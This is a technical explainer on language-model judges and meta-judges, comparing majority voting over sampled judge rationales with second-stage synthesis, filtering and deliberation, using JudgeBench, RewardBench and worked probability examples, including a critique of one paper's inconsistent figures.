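# Meta-judges over sampled judge rationales: when a second model call beats majority voting

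## Judges, sampled rationales and the ways to combine them

A language-model judge is a large language model that evaluates text written by another model. Developers turned to judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which measure how many words an answer shares with a reference text, are of little use when a question has many good answers. Judges now rank chatbots, clean training data, supply the reward signal for training new models, and pick the best of several candidate answers.

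A judge can give different opinions on the same case, so a developer can run it ten times and combine the results. The usual method is a majority vote. The alternative is a meta-judge, a second model stage that takes the judge's decisions and written reasons as input. The original judge is then called the "base judge". The second stage does not necessarily add judging ability, and may only repeat the base judge's errors at extra cost.

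### What a judge produces

The verdict is the judge's decision. In pairwise choice, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. In scoring, it gives an answer a number, such as a score out of five. A judge can also mark an answer correct or incorrect, often against a trusted reference. The rationale is the written reasoning that comes with the verdict, and many papers call it a critique.

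Some judges write no rationale. Jev, a "decision model" that the company TypeSafe introduced in 2026, returns only a probability for each allowed label, so a meta-judge would have no rationales to read. Running such a model repeatedly also adds almost nothing. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) repeated 50 requests to five hosted decision models, and the verdict stayed the same for 96 to 100% of the requests.

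In an invented example with a judge that does give reasons, a user writes that a jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount and asks for the original price. Answer A is $100. Answer B is $96, with the working set out in neat steps. A is right, because 20% off $100 leaves $80, while 20% off $96 leaves $76.80. A developer runs one judge on this pair ten times, and it prefers B seven times and A three times. In five of the seven rationales for B, the judge takes 20% of $80, which is $16, and adds it back, the same mistake that Answer B makes. In the other two, it does no arithmetic and praises B's clear layout. In two of the three rationales for A, the judge divides 80 by 0.8, and in the third it takes 20% off each candidate price to see which gives $80.

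The ten runs differ because the software draws a language model's text at random, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero the software always takes the most likely token, and at higher values it takes less likely ones more often. An early draw can affect the verdict. Once a rationale has opened with "20% of 80 is 16", the most likely next step is to add 16 to 80, and the verdict follows from that.

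A judge's choice can vary with the order of the answers as well as by chance. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) ran the small open model Qwen3-8B without random sampling, and its choice still changed on 22% of items when the answers swapped places. Ten samples that all show the answers in the same order share any bias that order causes.

### Counting the verdicts

A majority vote takes the most frequent verdict. With m samples whose verdicts are a₁ to aₘ, it returns the verdict a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the jacket, the sum is 7 for B and 3 for A, so the vote returns B, which is wrong. Ninety more samples would probably bring the count to about 70 for B and 30 for A, making the vote more stable but still wrong.

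*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) bases voting on the idea that different sound routes to a solution reach the same answer more often than different faulty routes do. That is plausible when a model solves a problem with an open-ended answer. If ten attempts at the jacket question gave $100 four times, $96 three times and three other prices once each, $100 would win with only four votes. But a pairwise judge has only two verdicts to choose from, so every faulty rationale ends at the same wrong verdict, B, and the right verdict needs more than half of the votes.

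Numerical scores can be summed or averaged instead of counted as votes. Suppose the ten samples had scored both answers out of ten. If the seven give B an 8 and A a 4, and the three give A a 9 and B a 3, B wins with an average of 6.5 to A's 5.5. But if the seven slightly prefer B (7 to 6) and the three strongly prefer A (10 to 2), A wins by 7.2 to 5.5. Averaging can therefore overturn a majority vote, but this helps only if strong preferences tend to be right.

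A related test by Wang and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They weighted each sampled solution by the probability the model had assigned to its text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Google's PaLM-540B reached 74.1% with the better version of these weights and 74.4% with a plain vote. The model had given its right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability, so the weights did little to distinguish them.

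### What a reader of the rationales could do

Majority voting discards the rationales, which in the jacket case contain everything needed to reach the right verdict. Five of the seven votes for B depend on the same step, which a reader can check by taking 20% off $96. The other two are not based on any calculation. One of the three rationales for A already includes the decisive check, and a reader who repeats it has good grounds to choose A despite the 7–3 majority for B.

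A model in the reader's place might not do this. It could count the votes and return B, or treat five matching rationales as five independent confirmations. It could also make the same mistake with the discount, which is a real possibility if the reader is the same model as the judge. Conversely, in a case where the seven are right, a fluent but wrong rationale among the three might persuade the reader to overturn a correct verdict.

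### Three jobs under one name

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes judges, which evaluate a model's answers, from meta-judges, which evaluate a judge's evaluation. This definition of a meta-judge covers systems with quite different purposes.

In *synthesis*, one model call receives the question, both answers and all ten rationales, and gives the final verdict. Silva and colleagues describe two versions that Ma and colleagues compared in 2025. In "Select", the meta-judge summarises the judgments and picks the strongest. In "Conclude", it writes its own verdict based on the pool. Neither version takes a vote, so the result depends on a single reading of the rationales.

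*Filtering* keeps the majority vote but counts only the rationales that the meta-judge scores highest. For A to win in the jacket example, a filter that keeps all three rationales for A must discard at least five of the seven for B. Li, Mohamud and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges*, had several language models score each judgment from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including accuracy and logical soundness, and kept the judgments that scored above 4.5. They measured precision, the share of kept judgments that are right. This differs from accuracy over all cases because a case drops out of the calculation if all its judgments fall below the threshold. The scorer can also be a meta reward model, trained to score each rationale by how likely it is to be right.

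A meta-judge can *choose training data*. It compares two of the judge's rationales on the same case, and the better and the worse one become a training example. In the jacket case, a rationale that divides 80 by 0.8 would make a good "chosen" text, and one that adds back $16 a good "rejected" text. The verdict on that case doesn't change, and any benefit appears in the judge's later work. The best-known design is from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), in which one model acts as author, judge and meta-judge.

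Researchers also use "meta-judging" and "meta-evaluation" to mean grading judges against human or objective labels. This is a separate activity that doesn't decide cases or train judges.

### Where the designs came from

Voting over samples was first used to solve problems and later to judge. Wang and colleagues published self-consistency in March 2022; with 40 samples per question, it raised PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. In November 2023, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues replaced the count with a model call in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*. The model sees all the samples in one prompt and picks the most consistent one, so the method also works for summaries and other texts that can't be tallied. On maths, where a tally is possible, it only matched the vote (90.2% against 90.4% on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L). This is because the model is told to look for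 consistency, so given the ten jacket rationales, it should pick one for B. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) notes that the design requires an extra pass over a newly built prompt, adds delay, and may introduce bias from the model that does the picking.

Work in 2024 and 2025 shifted its focus from consistency to quality. Meta-Rewarding had a model choose the more accurate of two judgments and trained on its choices. In 2025, Li, Mohamud and colleagues built their scoring panel, and DeepSeek trained a meta reward model to filter the votes of its own judge, DeepSeek-GRM.

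### JudgeBench and RewardBench

Most of the numbers in this literature come from two benchmarks. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. Its creators took hard questions with known answers, sampled several answers to each from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and kept the questions that the model got right on some tries and wrong on others. Each pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so differences in style give the judge little help. The main set has 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only a quarter of the pairs.

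GPT-4o scored 56.6% under that rule, and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 80.9% at its highest effort. Tan and colleagues also had the models solve the questions directly. GPT-4o solved 54.6%, close to its score as a judge, and the other three models they tested also scored about the same on both tasks overall. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged pairs of its own answers, its score fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. Both findings matter for meta-judges, because a second stage that uses the base judge's model has the same weakness on the question when it reads the rationales.

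*RewardBench* covers more ground and is easier. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built it for reward models, which score each answer without writing reasons. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the model gets the item right if it scores the better answer higher. The four main sections (chat, hard chat, safety, reasoning) hold 2,985 items. The best open model in their 2024 ranking scored 89.0 out of 100.

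In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the same judges on both benchmarks, which makes the difference between the benchmarks easy to see. Neither column is comparable with the original papers, because the judges saw each pair in one order and gave a verdict without a rationale, the reasoning models ran mostly at low effort, and the RewardBench figures come from a sample of 1,500 pairs.

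| Judge | RewardBench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| Skywork V2 8B (reward model) | 94.0 | 71.1 |

The GPT models' scores span about four points on RewardBench and 29 on JudgeBench. The small Skywork reward model ranks near the top on RewardBench but far down on JudgeBench, and Nandakishore found the same pattern with a different sample (97.6% and 76.4%). A high RewardBench score is thus weak evidence that a judge can check a hard answer. Because scores had bunched near the top, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor in *RewardBench 2*, on which models score about 20 points lower on average.

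Subramanian obtained the highest JudgeBench score among these 2026 measurements, 94.7%, from Claude Opus 5.5 with extended thinking, in a single run averaged over both orders. GPT-5.6 scored 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without it, so longer thinking within one call added nearly nine points. Most experiments with meta-judges used models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o's original score corresponds to about 152 failures on the 350 pairs, while Opus 5.5's corresponds to about 19 under a more lenient scoring rule. A second stage that corrects many of GPT-4o's verdicts would have far fewer to correct for Opus 5.5, and nearly every Opus 5.5 verdict it overturned would have been right.

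## Measuring what majority voting leaves wrong

A second model stage can improve on a majority vote only in the cases the vote gets wrong. Before building one, a developer needs to know how common those cases are and whether their sampled rationales contain anything the second stage could use to correct the vote.

### When more votes help

Let p be the probability that one sampled verdict on a particular case is right. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and the developer draws an odd number k of them. The majority is right if at least (k + 1)/2 of the samples are right, which happens with probability

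P(k) = Σ C(k, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = (k + 1)/2 to j = k.

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j verdicts out of k. In the jacket example three verdicts in ten were right, so p is perhaps 0.3. One call would then be right 30% of the time, and a nine-vote majority only 9.9% of the time. On a case with p = 0.7, the figures are 70% and 90.1%.

The turning point is p = 0.5. To see why, add two more verdicts to an existing vote. They change the result only if the majority led by a single vote and both new verdicts go against it. With m = (k + 1)/2, the chance that this repairs a wrong majority, minus the chance that it spoils a right one, is

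P(k + 2) − P(k) = C(k, m) · [p(1 − p)]ᵐ · (2p − 1).

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so the sign depends only on 2p − 1. Each extra pair of votes makes the majority verdict more likely to be right if p is above 0.5, and more likely to be wrong if p is below 0.5.

Close cases also take many votes. A theorem in *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that the number of samples voting needs grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. With two verdicts, Δ is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the right verdict. The theorem guarantees a 95% chance of a right majority with ten samples when p is 0.9, and with about 600 when p is 0.55. A perfect selector, which always recognises a right answer among the samples, needs a number of samples that grows only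 with 1/Δ.

### A worked example

In a benchmark, p varies from case to case. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis et al., 2024) studies the simplest mixture, in which every case is either easy or hard. The table gives the percentage of right verdicts under several rules when 80% of cases are easy, with p = 0.9, and 20% are hard, with p = 0.2. The perfect reader in the last row returns the right verdict whenever at least one of the nine samples contains it.

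| Rule | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 90.0 | 20.0 | 76.0 |
| Three votes | 97.2 | 10.4 | 79.8 |
| Five votes | 99.1 | 5.8 | 80.5 |
| Nine votes | 99.9 | 2.0 | 80.3 |
| Nine votes, right ones count double | 100.0 | 17.4 | 83.5 |
| Nine votes, right ones count fourfold | 100.0 | 56.4 | 91.3 |
| Perfect reader of nine samples | 100.0 | 86.6 | 97.3 |

Majority voting improves on a single call by at most about four points. Five votes do slightly better than nine, because after five votes accuracy can barely rise on the easy cases but can still fall by a few per cent on the hard ones. With unlimited votes the score would settle at 80%. Chen, Davis and colleagues saw the same rise and fall when they ran GPT-3.5 on 500 fact-checking questions with up to 1,000 calls each. On one hard question, the model gave the right label 34% of the time and a particular wrong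 label 56% of the time, so more calls made the wrong label more likely to win.

With nine samples, a meta-judge could recover at most 17 points, the gap between 80.3% and 97.3%. A real meta-judge would recover less, and the two weighted rows give an idea of how much less. They extend an illustration in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), where an oracle gives every right sample twice the weight of a wrong one, so right samples win with more than a third of the votes instead of more than half. Even though the oracle never mistakes a wrong rationale for a right one, doubling the weight recovers only 3.2 of the 17 points, because the hard cases average fewer than two right samples in nine.

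The formula applies to each case separately, so using the average accuracy in it would be a mistake. If p were 0.76 for every case, nine votes would score 95.8% instead of 80.3%. The benefit of voting depends on how p is spread across cases.

### How one judge's errors were spread

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured that spread for a real judge. Its benchmark pairs a long model output with a single requirement, called a rubric, and the judge decides whether the output meets it. In the agentic-coding part, the output is the full record of a software agent's work, about 49,000 tokens on average, and a rubric might require the agent to read a file before editing it. Two groups of annotators labelled all the items separately, agreed on 90.4% of them, and settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

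Peng and colleagues tested voting by running six judges nine times each on a fixed subset of about a fifth of the items. On agentic coding, five of the six scored between 0.6 and 4.0 points higher with nine votes than with one, and most of the gain came within the first five votes. The sixth, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.6 points higher with three votes than with one, but 3.6 points lower with nine. These scores are balanced accuracy, which gives satisfied and unsatisfied rubrics equal weight, so a few errors on the rarer unsatisfied rubrics can change the score substantially.

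To explain the fall, they estimated p for each rubric as the share of GPT-OSS-120B's nine runs that matched the human label. The estimate was above 0.5 for 80.2% of the rubrics. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine.

The final zero follows from how the low group is defined, not from the judge's behavior. A rubric enters the low group if at most four of its nine runs were right, and the nine-vote majority counts those same runs, so the majority is wrong for every rubric in the group. The high group must reach 100% at nine votes for the same reason. Chance also puts some rubrics in the wrong group. A rubric with a true p of 0.55 has a 38% chance of four or fewer right runs in nine, and it would then look like a case that voting makes worse, although more votes would help it.

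The 10.5% is more informative because it means the average rubric in the low group had just under one right run in nine, whereas borderline cases with bad luck would have had three or four. If each smaller vote averages over every way of choosing that many runs from the nine, the published percentages fit a subset of 177 rubrics with 35 in the low group. Of those 35, 21 had no right run, five had one, two had two, four had three and three had four. The vote was therefore right on 142 of the 177 rubrics (80.2%), and a perfect reader of the same nine runs would have been right on 156 (88.1%). The gap of about eight points is less than half the gap in the worked example.

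A cleaner design estimates p from one set of runs and scores the vote on another. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, estimated how much reusing the same runs can inflate a result. He drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, but average accuracy still rose by three or four points because a few questions gained a lot. An oracle that picked the best number of votes for each question scored 14 and 17 points above a single sample. When he picked the number on half of the samples and scored it on the other half, the oracle's score fell by 2.2 and 2.6 points, and he put the full overstatement at four to five points after a further check. Peng and colleagues also grouped items and scored the vote on the same runs, with far fewer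 runs per item.

Wrong majorities are also hard to spot from the vote count. In the reconstruction above, 21 of the 35 wrong majorities were unanimous. Bahuguna found that when Qwen's samples agreed most strongly, the winning answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, lower than when its samples disagreed. Those are weak models on very hard questions, and agreement may be a better guide elsewhere. Still, a developer who sends only close votes to a meta-judge may miss most of the errors.

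### The condition for beating the vote

Suppose that the majority vote is wrong on a share w of cases. The meta-judge turns a share c of those wrong majorities right, and it turns a share d of the right majorities wrong. The vote alone has accuracy 1 − w. With the meta-judge, accuracy is (1 − w)(1 − d) + w·c. Subtracting the first from the second gives

gain = w·c − (1 − w)·d,

which is positive only if c/d is greater than (1 − w)/w.

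With w = 0.2, c/d must exceed 4. Out of 100 cases, 20 have a wrong majority and 80 have a right one. A meta-judge that corrects six of the 20 (c = 30%) and damages four of the 80 (d = 5%) gains two points. If it damages eight of the 80, it loses two points, even though c is still three times d. The condition is harder to meet when the base judge is better. The ratio must exceed 9 at w = 0.1, and 19 at w = 0.05, which is about the error rate of Claude Opus 5.5 on JudgeBench.

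For comparison, suppose that in the worked example a tenth call to the same judge assesses each case afresh and its verdict replaces the vote. This call corrects about 20% of the wrong majorities and damages about 10% of the right ones. The ratio of these rates is two, but the condition requires four, so accuracy drops by 4.3 points to 76.0%, the accuracy of a single call. A second stage that reads the rationales has to do considerably better than this to be worth having.

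In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) use the same accounting with counts instead of rates. They call a wrong-to-right change a rescue and a right-to-wrong change a regression, and the gain is rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. For two-way verdicts, every overturned majority is either a rescue or a regression, so the meta-judge helps exactly when more than half of the majorities it overturns were wrong.

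Ma and Zhang's experiments illustrate c and d with maths answers rather than judging. Three open models answered 150 competition questions 16 times each, and the majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, so c/d had to exceed 3.6 for a second step to improve accuracy. In one method, the model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and a different answer replaced the vote if at least five programs agreed on it. Per 100 questions, this produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions. The method therefore corrected 13% of wrong votes (c) and overturned 0.9% of right ones (d), a ratio of about 15. It corrected few errors but still raised accuracy because it overturned so few correct answers. Requiring six programs to agree reduced regressions to zero and rescues only to 2.59.

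Eight more written solutions from the same model helped much less. Under the five-of-eight rule, they changed the answer on 1% of questions and raised accuracy by 0.74 points. When the original vote was wrong, the new solutions usually failed to agree on any answer, and 31% of the time they confirmed the wrong one. In a side experiment closer to a meta-judge, the larger model gpt-oss-120b received each question with its five most common answers and chose one. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points on one set of questions and fell by 1.1 on another, so a single test set can be misleading even about whether the method helps or hurts.

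Overall accuracy is a poor guide to c and d, because a model can do well on cases that the vote already gets right and badly on the rest. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which a second model's verdict replaced one of seven votes. This can change the result only in cases that a single vote decides. On those cases, accuracy rose by 24.2 points with one pairing of models and fell by 11.2 when the two models swapped roles. The difference came from the second model's separate accuracies on narrowly right and narrowly wrong majorities. But the votes were labels of "correct" or "incorrect", and under an ordinary vote over answers the loss shrank to 0.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

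The value of knowing when to trust the second stage is also simple to calculate. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) compares a single answer with a five-sample vote and shows that an oracle that always picks the better of the two beats always voting by exactly the share of cases where the single answer is right and the vote is wrong. In the worst of its 12 set-ups, with a very small model, that share was seven percentage points. Similarly, a perfect rule for when to keep the majority verdict would add exactly (1 − w)·d to the meta-judge's accuracy. A developer with labelled cases can calculate this gain before building such a rule.

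### Why the ceiling is too high

The perfect reader never overturns a correct majority, and it corrects every wrong majority when at least one sample is right. Its accuracy is 1 minus the share of cases where every sample is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applies the same definition to a panel of different judges. A developer can calculate this upper limit from labelled cases without building a second stage, but it is usually well above what a real second stage achieves.

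The worked example makes the ceiling even more generous by setting p to 0.2 for every hard case, so 86% of wrong majorities include at least one right sample. In Ma and Zhang's data, only 43% of wrong majorities did, and the ceiling was 87.7%. In the reconstructed rubric figures, 14 of 35 did, or 40%. Lowering p on the hard cases from 0.2 to 0.05 brings the example close to both. Majority voting over nine samples then scores 79.9%, almost the same as before, but a perfect reader's score drops from 97.3% to 87.4%. Two judges can therefore have nearly the same voting score but differ greatly in how many wrong votes a meta-judge could correct.

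Repeated samples from one judge also vary much less than their number suggests. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that ten verdicts from one judge carried as much information as one to two independent verdicts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that even ten different judges were worth only about 3.5 independent ones. In a simulation, Zhang and Martinez held the accuracy of a single verdict at about 86% and varied the correlation between verdicts on the same item. Ten votes reached 99.6% accuracy when the verdicts were independent, 88.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 86.5% at 0.9, which is about the same as a single verdict. Even a meta-judge that read the rationales perfectly would be limited by this correlation, because all ten samples are wrong on many of the items the judge gets wrong.

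Two-way verdicts also raise the ceiling by making lucky guesses likely. If the judge picks at random, nine samples contain at least one right verdict 99.8% of the time. The perfect reader gets credit for nearly all of these cases, even though the rationale for a lucky verdict gives a real reader no grounds for choosing it. In the jacket example, a vote for A because A is shorter would count towards the ceiling as much as one based on dividing 80 by 0.8. A more realistic ceiling would count only right verdicts with sound rationales, which means that somebody has to read a sample of the rationales.

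The ceiling is strict only for a meta-judge that chooses among the sampled verdicts. A meta-judge that writes its own verdict can overrule a unanimous panel, for instance by working out the jacket price itself. It is then acting as another judge, so the developer should also test how well the same model judges the case without the rationales.

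## Giving all the rationales to one model for a final verdict

In synthesis, a single model call reads all the sampled rationales and writes the final verdict, regardless of how the samples voted. *RTLC* (Morandi, 2026) describes such a pipeline and compares it with a vote over the same ten samples.

### From ten samples to one prompt

RTLC stands for the pipeline's three stages: Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique. The first stage only wraps the case in fixed instructions for the judge to study the material, explain the topic in plain words to somebody who doesn't know it, find the gaps in that explanation, and then simplify and review it. In the second stage, the judge answers this prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.4. Each reply ends with the letter A or B in a fixed format, so a program can extract the verdict.

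In the third stage, synthesis, the same model receives the question and all ten replies, with instructions to act as a "critical researcher". It lists each reply's strengths, weaknesses, faulty logic and missing information. It then compares the replies, picks the most promising one, and writes a full answer that builds on the strengths and avoids the flaws. In the jacket example, the model would have to comment on the step where five of the rationales take 20% of $80, whereas a model that only had to name a winner could ignore that step and count votes.

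The instruction in the prompt matters as much as the material it contains. Universal Self-Consistency asks the model for the most consistent sample, while RTLC asks its critic for the best argument. RTLC's prompt also combines "Select" and "Conclude", two forms of synthesis that *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) examined separately. That study drew its pool from different models rather than repeated samples of one, and it left out majority rules to measure how bias shows up in the basic design.

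Morandi recommends ten samples, which may be good advice because further samples mostly repeat the earlier ones. The paper's own argument that more would add very little is weaker. A single structured reply is right 74% of the time, so if the samples were independent, all ten would be wrong only about once in 700,000 cases, and the critic would nearly always have a right verdict to find. This calculation applies an average accuracy to every case. On the same assumption, a majority vote over nine samples would be right 94% of the time, but Morandi measured 77.7% with ten. The paper concedes that the samples are correlated, and on some coding pairs all ten make the same mistake.

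The samples also have to differ, or the critic has nothing to compare. Morandi tried seven temperatures between 0 and 1 on 50 pairs. At 0 the ten replies were all the same, and accuracy was 73.0%. Accuracy was between 77.5 and 78.0% for temperatures from 0.3 to 0.6, and fell to 75.5% at 1.0, where the critic had many garbled replies to dismiss. With 50 pairs, each pair counts for two points, so the best and worst temperatures differ by only two or three pairs. The results support a moderate temperature but can't show whether 0.4 is better than nearby values.

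The order of the answers being judged and the order of the rationales can both matter. RTLC builds the judging prompt once and reuses it for all ten samples, so the critic reads ten rationales with the same order bias. A developer can avoid this by using each answer order for half of the samples and relabelling the verdicts before the critic reads them. The order of the rationales is a smaller concern when they all come from one prompt, because it is already random. It matters more if a program sorts them by verdict or always puts the same model's judgment in the same position. *Judging with Many Minds* mentions this position bias in the meta-judge as a possible confounder.

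The critic failed to produce a usable verdict on five of Morandi's 350 pairs (1.4%), and the paper counts all five as wrong. This is the right choice for a test, because falling back on the vote would have credited the critic with the vote's successes. In ordinary use, the fallback requires no extra model calls, and it would recover about four of the five pairs if the vote is as accurate on them as on the rest.

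### What the critic added to the vote

Morandi used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every call and tested on the 350 main pairs of JudgeBench. A pair counts as right if the judge names the better answer, and the judge doesn't have to do so with the answers in both orders. Random guessing would therefore score 50%, and the figures aren't comparable with Tan and colleagues' figures.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Pairs right (of 350) |
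|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one call | 64.6 | 226 |
| Structured prompt with self-critique, one call | 70.4 | – |
| Structured prompt, one call | 74.0 | 259 |
| Structured prompt, majority of ten | 77.7 | 272 |
| Structured prompt, synthesis of ten | 78.6 | 275 |

Synthesis beats the plain prompt by 14 points, the paper's headline result, but the structured prompt alone accounts for 9.4 of them. The plain prompt asks only for a letter, so much of the 9.4-point gain may come from letting the model reason before it answers. GPT-5.6 gained nearly as much on JudgeBench when Subramanian switched its reasoning on. Morandi did find the teaching instructions 3 to 7 points better than other ways of eliciting reasoning, including a plain "think step by step", on 50 pairs. If those pairs were among the 350 in the test set, Morandi chose the prompt partly on test data. In preliminary experiments, the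 fixed answer format accounted for about 3 of the 9.4 points.

Majority voting adds another 3.7 points, and replacing the vote with the critic adds 0.9 more, or three pairs out of 350. The critic's reply is about 700 tokens, roughly the length of one and a half extra samples.

In the self-critique test, the model received the structured instructions plus a request to assess its own reasoning before answering, all in one call. Oddly, it did 3.6 points worse than a single structured call without the request. Morandi's explanation is that a model can't recover within one reply from committing early to a wrong answer, while a critic with ten replies has alternatives to weigh. That could explain why self-critique didn't raise the score, but it doesn't explain the drop.

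To check that the result wasn't a fluke, Morandi reran the pipeline three times on 100 of the pairs. Synthesis averaged 78.0%, the vote 77.4% and a single structured reply 73.6%. Synthesis again beat the vote, but only by 0.6 points, or less than one pair per run. That gap is no larger than the run-to-run standard deviations, which were 0.7 points for synthesis and 0.6 for the vote.

The paper works through only one case in full, a legal question about when a court may hear evidence of a person's character. The plain prompt produced the wrong answer, seven of the ten structured samples gave the right one, and the critic chose the same answer as those seven. A majority vote would have given the same answer without the extra call.

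### Checking RTLC's arithmetic

The paper's best evidence for the critic is that, as Morandi reports, it was right on 18 of the 24 pairs where it disagreed with the vote. That would mean it corrected 18 wrong majorities and damaged 6 right ones, a net gain of 12 pairs, or 3.4 points. It would have corrected 23% of the 78 wrong majorities and damaged 2% of the 272 right ones. The ratio of those rates would be about 10, and 3.5 is enough to meet the correction/damage condition.

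However, the reported accuracies differ by only three pairs. The five unparseable replies can't explain why the gap is so small. Even if the vote had been right on all five, and none of them was among the 24, the net gain would still be seven pairs. The 24 disagreements alone can't produce a difference of three either, because exactly one side is right in each, so the difference must be even.

It matters which figure is wrong. If the critic and the vote were equally good, a split as uneven as 18 to 6 would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so it would be fair evidence that reading the rationales helps. A split as uneven as 14 to 10, which is much closer to the reported accuracies, would happen more than half the time. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the paper supports only the claim that synthesis did about as well as the vote.

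The token counts are also inconsistent. Morandi puts the average structured reply at about 480 tokens, so ten replies come to about 4,800, but the critic's input is given as about 1,200. Either that count is wrong or the critic saw only a quarter of each reply. Seeing only a quarter would undermine the method's rationale, which is that the critic can compare the quality of the arguments in all ten chains of reasoning at once.

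The cost figures don't match either. A structured reply of 480 tokens is 96 times as long as the plain prompt's five-token reply, but the paper reports a ratio of about 4. For the full pipeline, the token counts imply a ratio of more than 1,000, but the paper reports about 47. Counting input as well as output gives ratios of roughly 3 and 41, which are close to the published ones.

Several accuracies are also impossible as reported. No whole number of pairs out of 350 gives 70.4%. A run over 50 pairs can't score 73.0% or 77.5%, and three runs over 100 pairs can't average 77.4% or 73.6%. Rounding or averaging over further runs might explain some of these. Morandi constructed the paper's chart of gains by subject from JudgeBench's category sizes so that it would reproduce the overall scores, so the chart isn't a measurement.

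### When the verdicts are hard to count

Morandi's case for a critic rests on more than accuracy, because a vote needs a small set of possible verdicts and some judging tasks don't have one. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied such a task at Amazon in *Reasoning Jury*. Their judges read a long solution in numbered steps and list the faulty ones. They describe each error, rate its severity and quote evidence for it.

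Suppose three judges check a solution in which steps 3, 5 and 8 are wrong. One judge flags step 3, another flags step 5, and the last flags steps 3 and 8. A majority vote keeps only step 3, because no other step has two votes. The union of their flags includes all three errors, but it would also include any false alarms.

Wang, Singh and colleagues tested this on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to recent competition maths problems in which human annotators marked the faulty steps. Their main score, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps the jury flags and the share of sound steps it leaves alone. They formed four juries from different models and two from three samples of a single model, the arrangement closest to sampling one judge repeatedly.

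Besides majority voting and the union, they tried two ways of combining the findings with a model. In synthesis, which they call consolidation, one call receives the problem, the solution and every judge's findings, and writes the final list. In deliberation, the judges argue under a moderator that sees only the discussion. The moderator picks the next speaker and asks it to defend or concede a point, and the speaker rereads the solution and replies. When the judges have no more arguments, the moderator collects the findings that a majority endorsed or that nobody contested.

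| Jury | Best single judge | Majority vote | Union | Synthesis | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 83.2 | 84.4 |
| The same jury without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Five large open models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 |
| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Three samples of GPT-OSS-120B | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 82.3 |
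| Three samples of Qwen3.6-27B | 60.7 | 54.5 | 73.5 | – | 72.5 |

Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points below deliberation, and below the best single judge in every jury, mainly because its threshold was too high. With three samples of GPT-OSS-120B, the vote found 52% of the faulty steps, no more than a single sample did, while the union of the three samples' flags found 74%. Precision, the share of flagged steps that were faulty, fell only from about 85% for a single sample to 81% for the union. The judge missed many errors, but its flags were usually correct, so a single flag was good evidence that a step was faulty.

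Most of the improvement over the vote therefore needs no second model. Deliberation beat the union in four of the six juries, by 0.9 to 2.9 points, and lost to it in the other two. Synthesis stayed within two points of the union and scored slightly below it in three of the five juries with a reported synthesis score. The 95% confidence intervals are about three points either way, which is too wide to rank the three methods reliably. On DeltaBench, a second benchmark that also covers science, coding and general reasoning, three samples of GPT-OSS-120B scored 61.7 with the union, 61.5 with deliberation and 54.0 with the majority vote.

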